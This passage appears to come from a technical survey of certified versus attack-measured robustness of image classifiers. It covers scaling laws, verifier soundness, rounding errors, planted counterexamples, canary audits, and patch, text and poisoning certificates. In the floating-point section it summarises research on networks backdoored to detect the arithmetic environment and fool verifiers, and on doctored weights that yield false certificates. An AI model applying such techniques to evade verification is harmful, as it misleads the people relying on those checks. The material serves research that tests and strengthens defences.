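More data and compute will not raise the empirical record much further. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which predict accuracy under attack from the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. Earlier record-holding networks used more compute than their robustness required, and part of the gain to 74% came from using it more efficiently.

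The same laws predict that accuracy under attack will rise slowly and then level off at about 90%. Brau and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as the 74% network used. Unless someone finds a better method, the best empirical accuracy should stay closer to 74% than to 90% for some time, which gives certified training a chance to catch up.

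### Do attack scores overstate robustness?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so part of the 34-point gap may come from adversarial examples that the attack missed. Under AutoAttack, the network still classified 74 of every 100 images correctly. For missed examples to explain the whole gap, AutoAttack would need to have missed them on 34 of those 74 images, or nearly half.

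Attacks probably don't overestimate the robustness of an adversarially trained network by much. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of the network from Mądry's group by only 3 points, and on networks small enough for exact verification, most or all of the images for which PGD found no adversarial example had none. An error of a few points is plausible, but a much larger one would require an unusual network like those in SoundnessBench.

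The maintainers of RobustBench try to limit the error by inviting outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack warns that its score may be too high. They lower a network's score if a better attack succeeds. A record that has stood on the public leaderboard since 2024 has had some exposure to such attempts, though the leaderboard doesn't show how many people tried.

Accuracy measured under attack can also understate a network's robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations within the allowed radius change the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. A network that changes its answer on such an image has arguably made no mistake, but the change still lowers its score. The human evaluation was small,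 so the 90% figure is rough.

The four explanations overlap, and some have better evidence than others. At 8/255, loose proofs on the certified networks and weak attacks on the empirical ones could each account for a few points of the gap, or up to 14 for ℓ∞-distance networks. The rest comes from differences between the networks themselves. Judging by the ℓ2 results, unequal data and compute probably explain much of this remainder, but nobody has tested that by training a certified ℓ∞ network on the same 300 million images.

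### Plotting ℓ2 certificates against ℓ∞ attacks

Dhar and colleagues present HyCAS, a hybrid of smoothing and Lipschitz bounds, as a way to narrow the gap between certified and empirical robustness. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they plot certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii alongside accuracy under APGD, the improved PGD used in AutoAttack, at several ℓ∞ radii. At small perturbations, empirical accuracy is well above certified accuracy, which they attribute to conservative certificates. They attribute the even wider gap at large perturbations to the mismatch between the two norms.

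The two curves measure robustness to different sets of perturbations, so the vertical distance between them is not a gap in the sense used for the record-holders. An ℓ2 radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 1.1/255. It also allows changes that no small ℓ∞ radius does, such as altering one colour value by a quarter of its range. The curves' relative positions depend on which ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii the plot pairs.

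Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ gives a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With noise of σ = 0.5, HyCAS certifies 23.4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0, so its certified accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 lies between those two figures. Subtracting that accuracy from the APGD accuracy at 8/255 would give a true gap for one network, but the gap would be wide because the conversion greatly understates certified ℓ∞ robustness.

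Certified and empirical scores both fall for any classifier as perturbations get larger. Dhar and colleagues also describe the plot as a trade-off because empirical robustness falls as the certified radius grows, but showing a trade-off requires changing the network while holding the radii fixed. Their comparison of two noise levels does this. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 70.1% to 65.3% and raised it at radius 2 from 8.5% to 12.5%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 2 rose from 5.4% to 24.8%.

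There are reasons to distrust both curves. The certificate assumes that the whole network's Lipschitz constant is at most 2, which is doubtful. If ten blocks each doubled the constant, every certified radius would be 512 times smaller. Even if the certificate holds, HyCAS's certified accuracy is below the best results on the 2022 leaderboard, with 70.1% against 81% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 and 24.8% against 30.4% on ImageNet at radius 2.

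HyCAS's measured accuracy under attack may be too high because HyCAS draws new internal noise on every run. Dhar and colleagues say this noise hinders longer attacks, but the randomised defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had also hindered standard attacks. On a set of chest X-rays, APGD at 8/255 lowered HyCAS's accuracy only from 89.5% to 88.6%. Researchers need to test such a small drop with an attack designed to account for the noise before treating it as evidence of robustness.

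### Is there a ceiling on certified training?

Li and colleagues write that verification faces proven barriers, but that certified training can improve robustness "without known theoretical limitations". They cite proofs that networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function, and a proof that interval training converges under certain assumptions. They conclude that certified accuracy could match clean accuracy with training that generalises, and cite a result that such training is achievable wherever an efficient complete verifier exists.

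The condition that training must generalise is where the doubts begin. Prach and Lampert prove that in some cases a robust classifier exists but no learner can find it from a limited number of examples. Their "No Free Robustness" theorem constructs a family of two-class problems for any number n of training examples:

1. Each input has d values, where d is log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random.
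2. A fixed table assigns a label, +1 or −1, to every combination of those values. The table's entries are themselves random.
3. The last value is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

A classifier that uses the sign of the last value is always right, so accurate classification is trivial to learn. But an attacker with a budget of δ can set that value to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the table instead. With 1,024 training examples, d is 17 and the table has 65,536 entries. The examples reveal at most one entry in 64, and the learner can only guess the rest. Its robust accuracy, averaged over the family, stays below 51%, even though a classifier with the full table would reach 100%.

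The construction is artificial, but Prach and Lampert looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10. They used principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. A small perturbation can erase the information in directions with little variation.

| Components kept (of 3,072) | Share of the variation | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
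|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Much of the information an ordinary network uses to classify new images is thus in directions too faint for a robust network to rely on. When Prach and Lampert kept the first 16 components and the faint ones but removed those in between, an ordinary network still reached 86% accuracy, while certified accuracy fell to 35%. The strong directions were enough to fit the training images robustly, but they contained little information that generalised.

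A second theorem gives an amount of data that is always enough if a classifier robust to ℓ∞ changes of δ exists. With 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples, copying the label of the nearest training image achieves 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2. For robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this comes to 37 · 16³⁰⁷² examples, a number with about 3,700 digits. Natural images are far more regular than the worst case, so the real requirement must be much lower, but neither theorem shows how much lower.

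The main argument against a low ceiling is that people classify these images accurately and are rarely misled by small changes. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists, and Prach and Lampert reject the idea that accuracy and robustness are incompatible on such tasks. Their results suggest that the obstacle is a shortage of data. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues wrote, since a shortage of data is not a theoretical limit on certified training, but it may be just as hard to overcome in practice.

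The estimate of human performance suggests a ceiling of roughly 90% on certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255. If about a tenth of the images have perturbed versions within that radius that people would label differently, then certifying a network above the ceiling would mean proving that it gives the wrong answer to some of those versions. The present record could more than double before reaching 90%.

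## What a certificate does and does not guarantee in use

On a benchmark, researchers can check each certified prediction against the correct label. A deployed system has no labels, so its certificates show only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

Suppose a system processes 100 inputs, certifies 60 of them at the chosen radius, and labels 45 of those 60 correctly. Its certified accuracy is 45%. The operator sees 60 certificates and cannot tell which 15 belong to wrong answers.

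### Certificates for inputs that someone has already attacked

An attacked input can receive a certificate. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a stop sign correctly, and an attacker alters the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 so that the network labels it "speed limit". If the altered image lies 0.2 from the nearest decision boundary, a verifier could certify "speed limit" for any radius below 0.2. The certificate would be valid because every image within that radius of the altered one gets the same label.

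If an attacker changes an image's predicted label by altering the image by a distance of 0.5, the certified radius of the altered image cannot exceed 0.5, because the original is that far away and has a different label. More generally, if an attacker can change inputs by at most ε and the input received has a certified radius above ε, the network would have given the unaltered input the same label. Any attack therefore had no effect on the label, which is wrong only if the network would also have mislabelled the original. To apply this rule, operators need to know the limit on an attacker's changes. Researchers assume such a limit, but operators rarely have one.

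### The argument that certification does not yet provide security

Cullen and colleagues argue that people overestimate what certificates contribute to security. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Papers often describe a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. More precisely, it is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently.
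2. That change of class could lead from a clean input to an adversarial one, from one wrong answer to another, or from an adversarial input back to the right answer.
3. A certificate therefore gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. Adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a boundary, but no theorem guarantees this. Only the absence of a certificate is a reliable signal.
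4. A published radius helps an attacker, who can skip the region where no adversarial example exists.
5. Words such as "guarantee" lead users to expect full protection and neglect other safeguards. The result may be "security theatre", which reassures people without making them safer.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definitions. Step 3 is right when nothing limits the attacker, but it overstates the value of a missing certificate. With BRONet-M, 22% of CIFAR-10 test images had no certificate at the largest radius but were still classified correctly under AutoAttack, and loose bounds may explain many of these. Step 4 is a good reason to hide radii from outsiders, but it matters less against an attacker who has the weights, as most papers assume, because that attacker can compute the radii. Step 5 is a prediction about how people behave. Cullen and colleagues support it mainly by analogy with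 differential privacy, where critics have warned that formal guarantees can turn into advertising.

An attacker can switch to a different norm from the one the certificate uses. An ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ1 changes up to the same radius, but only much smaller ℓ∞ changes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change thousands of pixels substantially, so it usually falls outside the certified region under any of the three norms.

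Cullen and colleagues recommend that operators show certified radii only to trusted users and treat them as one signal among several in assessing risk. They say researchers should compare methods by memory, running time and how well the work divides across processors, and test them on data that resembles real applications. Researchers should also explain what a radius means for a given dataset, since a radius of 2 might contain many other genuine inputs or none. Cullen and colleagues also call for certificates that cover several norms and more types of model, and for open, audited code modelled on OpenDP, a software library for differential privacy.

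They consider two objections. The first is that partial protection is still better than none. They reply that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. The second is that certification is still a research field for technical users, who understand its limits. They reply that technical users pass their claims on to people who don't understand those limits.

Defenders of certification could also point out that empirical scores have most of the same weaknesses. An operator who relies on adversarial training has no labels either, cannot tell attacked inputs from clean ones, and has no guarantee for any individual input. The critique is therefore a stronger objection to how people describe certificates than to computing them.

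### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most certificates are for a network that computes with real numbers, but a deployed network rounds almost every result. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. Rounding in either the verifier's calculation or the network's can invalidate a certificate.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example of a verifier error. A toy network has the scores t·x and −t·x for a tiny positive t. Its answer depends on the sign of x, so at x = 0 the slightest change can flip it. An existing Lipschitz certifier rounded the network's Lipschitz bound to 0, which implies that no perturbation can change the scores. A certifier that calculates with exact fractions gave a bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹².

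Using exact arithmetic in a certifier does not remove rounding errors from the network itself. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. On three ordinary single-precision networks, a search found false certificates, but only at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3 in the ℓ2 norm, an attack found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

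Murray then doctored the MNIST network by adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. This leaves the scores almost unchanged in real arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause rounding errors that the subtraction doesn't remove. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. The attack refuted 24 of these certificates. It also refuted 204 on a similarly doctored network for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 370 on one for CIFAR-10.

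Increasing the Lipschitz constant can't solve this, because rounding can shift the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier instead adds a bound on the rounding error anywhere in the ball to the margin it requires. It rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted and took only milliseconds per input. The stricter test eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measurements from a more precise run restored most of them.

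The order of operations also matters. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that in double precision 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. The researchers built networks with a backdoor that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and changes the network's behaviour only in a chosen environment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still be analysing a different function from the one in use.

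Smoothing has a similar weakness in principle. Its proof relies on heavy overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs, but rounding can leave traces of the original input. If a computer keeps three significant digits, a noisy copy of a black pixel (0) can equal 0.0123, but a noisy copy of a white pixel (1) cannot, since noise of −0.988 gives 0.012 and noise of −0.987 gives 0.013. A base classifier that checked the fourth decimal place could therefore tell apart copies that the proof treats as indistinguishable.

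Murray's results suggest that rounding is a minor concern for an organisation that trains its own network and uses standard radii. It matters more to anyone who downloads a network and relies on a certificate computed for it, because the supplier could have doctored the weights.

### Planting counterexamples to test verifiers

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. When one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the proof is right. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, Marabou reported proofs of every property in a vision-transformer benchmark, but these later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

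Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, address this by planting counterexamples at known points. They train each small network to give a wrong answer at those points and to resist PGD elsewhere. They then discard a planted point if PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, or AutoAttack finds a counterexample for its instance. The remaining 206 counterexamples, in 26 networks, are hard to find because the network is barely wrong there. On one network with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from the decision boundary.

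Three verifiers reported proofs that had to be false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" 10 of the 206 instances in at least one configuration, all on networks with average pooling, which replaces blocks of values with their mean. Both tools relied on a library that treated each block as starting exactly where the last one ended. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed this shared bug, which the library's developers fixed. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 instances, and its developers suspect the cause is the way it interacts with an external solver.

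The original benchmark mixes these instances with ordinary ones so that developers cannot assume every property is false. Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance in the version used in the 2025 VNN-COMP had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could have avoided penalties by never reporting a proof on that benchmark, but would still have had to find the counterexamples to score points.

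#### The revised rule for accepting counterexamples

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. This effectively loosened the limits, so the judges could have accepted both one tool's proof of the original property and another tool's counterexample to the looser version.

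Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter procedure for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. A counterexample earns full points if the output violates the property exactly or falls short of doing so by no more than 0.0001, but only an exact violation refutes a rival's claimed proof and can be used to penalise it.

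Suppose a property requires a positive margin. A tool submits an input as a counterexample because it calculated a margin of −0.00002, but the organisers' run gives +0.00003. The tool gets its 10 points, and so does a rival that claimed to have proved the property. The rule makes such decisions reproducible, but the reference run uses floating-point arithmetic, so it cannot show which tool is right about the real-number network. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require tools to submit proofs that others can check.

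### What one counterexample refutes

One valid counterexample refutes a certificate, but an empirical score already allows for failures. Successfully attacking one more image in a test set of 10,000 lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points, and successfully attacking an image outside the test set does not change it.

Probabilistic certificates can be false. At a 0.1% error rate, about ten in 10,000 could be. A single counterexample would refute the certificate for that input but would not show that the smoothing procedure is faulty.

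Jung and Szyller use this difference to audit defences with canaries, which are training images that the auditor deliberately mislabels. The auditor selects images likely to lie near a decision boundary, gives each the most plausible wrong label, and trains the network as usual. The auditor then takes the canaries whose wrong labels the network learned and looks for a small perturbation to each that restores the right label.

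The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the training images were canaries. MART and TRADES are variants of adversarial training. The attack budget was an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, except for smoothing, where it was an ℓ2 radius of 0.25.

| Defence | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries restored | Restored inside a certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 36.82% | 91.10% | – |
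| MART | 35.49% | 88.59% | – |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 64.29% | – |
| Randomized smoothing | 8.25% | 26.92% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 15.25% | 31.71% | 0% |

The high restoration rates reveal weaknesses that don't show up in the average, and they distinguish three adversarially trained networks with similar scores. They don't show that ordinary images are equally vulnerable. A canary still looks like its original class, so the network has learned its wrong label as an exception, and a small perturbation may be enough to reverse it.

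The audit found no false certificates, but this is only modest evidence that the certificates are sound, because a gradient attack aimed at one label could easily miss counterexamples like those in SoundnessBench. The canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images, averaging 0.061 against 0.449 under smoothing. About 4.6% of the audited CROWN-IBP canaries had a radius of zero. The other 95% had a certificate for a label that the auditors had deliberately made wrong, which directly illustrates Cullen and colleagues' point.

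### Patches, words and poisoned training data

Certification can also cover attacks that don't fit inside a small ball, but the resulting percentages often have a different meaning.

#### Patches

A patch attacker can change every pixel in one small area of an image, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, a defense against such attacks. For a certified image, HiCert guarantees that any patch up to the stated size that causes a wrong label will also trigger a warning, but it does not guarantee a correct label.

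HiCert classifies many copies of the image, each with a different area masked. For any possible patch, at least one mask hides it completely, so the copy with that mask is the same as it would be for the clean image. HiCert certifies a clean image if every masked copy gets either the true label or a wrong label with low confidence. It issues a warning whenever a masked copy gets a different label from the full image or has low confidence. If a patch on a certified image causes a wrong label, the copy that hides the patch will therefore meet one of these conditions and trigger a warning.

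On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, HiCert had a clean accuracy of 82.5% and a certified accuracy of 82.0%. An older rule, which requires every masked copy to have the true label, certified 69.3%. However, HiCert also warned about 48.6% of the clean images it classified correctly, so only 42.4% of all images got a correct label without a warning, compared with at least 69.3% under the older rule. A system that warned about every image would have a certified accuracy equal to its clean accuracy, so HiCert's half-point gap is not comparable with the gaps for pixel perturbations.

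Zhou, Wei and colleagues also ran an actual patch attack. For 94% of the images, HiCert detected every harmful version the attack produced, compared with 67.2% for the older rule. These figures include images that the network mislabels even without a patch, so the closest certified figure is the share of all images with a certificate, which was 93.8% for HiCert with 2% patches. The team found that the attack results and certified figures agreed more closely on ImageNet than on simpler datasets, and for small patches than for large ones.

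#### Words and prompts

An attacker can change every pixel in an image by 1/255 but must change text by replacing, inserting or deleting whole words. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable substitutes, there are 6²⁰ possible versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Testing all of them is infeasible, so verifiers convert the words to numbers and bound the network's output over a region that contains every version. Li and colleagues list verification methods extended to word substitutions but give no scores for them.

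On the safeNLP benchmark, attacks and proofs left no gap between empirical and certified robustness, but the proofs cover only regions of the values that represent each sentence. A new paraphrase is protected only if its values fall inside the region, and nothing ensures that they will.

Chatbot prompts are even harder to certify because the attacker may write the entire prompt, so there may be no original to measure a distance from. The output is also free text, and a changed answer isn't necessarily harmful. A useful certificate would need a definition of which prompts it covers and which outputs count as failures. Li and colleagues mention large language models only as a direction for future work.

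#### Poisoned training data

A poisoning attacker changes the training data instead of the input. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify classifiers that adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using only a few labelled examples. The standard test has five classes with ten examples each, and the attacker may replace a fixed number of examples with anything.

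The LeFCert method measures the distance from a new image to each example in a class, drops the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It also compares the image with the class's name, which the attacker cannot change. If it drops four distances at each end, four poisoned examples cannot push the average outside the range of the genuine distances, but five can, because one of them will remain after the trimming.

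On CIFAR-FS, a dataset of small photographs, clean accuracy was 98%. Certified accuracy was 96% with three poisoned examples and 0% with five. Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so the difference between 98% and 96% is one image. The paper's main comparison doesn't report accuracy under attack, but an attacker who can poison three examples could also choose not to, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot exceed 98%. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under that attack is therefore at most two percentage points with three poisoned examples. The guarantee covers only the 50 labelled examples, not the data used to train CLIP, and it assumes that nobody has altered the new image.

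### Choosing a method

In 2022, Li and colleagues recommended methods based on dataset size and the attacker's norm. Their recommendations are still a useful starting point, but several need correcting. Here, "small and medium" datasets are those up to about the size of Tiny ImageNet.

| Task | Advice in 2022 | Advice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium images, ℓ∞ | Linear relaxation or specially built layers, with matching training | At small radii, MTL-IBP or SABR training checked with α,β-CROWN; at 8/255, ℓ∞-distance networks or SortNet |
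| Small and medium images, ℓ2 | Smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded networks at small radii; smoothing at larger ones |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | Smoothing only | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser; LipNeXt if predictions must be fast or certificates deterministic |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Smoothing, at very small radii | Unchanged |
| ℓ1, any size | Smoothing | Unchanged |
| Finished small or medium network | Branch and bound or multi-neuron relaxation | α,β-CROWN or a similar tool |
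| Finished large network | IBP or smoothing, usually with trivial results | For ℓ2, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser; otherwise attacks |

The largest change is in ℓ2 robustness, where Lipschitz-bounded networks now match smoothing at small radii on CIFAR-10. Smoothing is still better at larger radii, with about 63% certified accuracy at 0.5, while LipNeXt reaches 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. Smoothing is also better on ImageNet, if the operator can accept its slower predictions and small chance of error.

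For ℓ1 perturbations, the choice is between uniform noise, whose certificates have some chance of error, and a discrete noise, whose certificates are deterministic. On Li and colleagues' ImageNet leaderboard, uniform noise reaches 55% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 48% at radius 2. The discrete noise reaches 49% and 45%, so removing the chance of error lowers certified accuracy by six percentage points at radius 1 and three at radius 2.

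Diffusion denoisers have also improved the options for certifying large trained networks, because they allow smoothing without retraining. The certificate applies only to the smoothed combination of denoiser and network, so an operator who deploys the original network alone has no guarantee from it.
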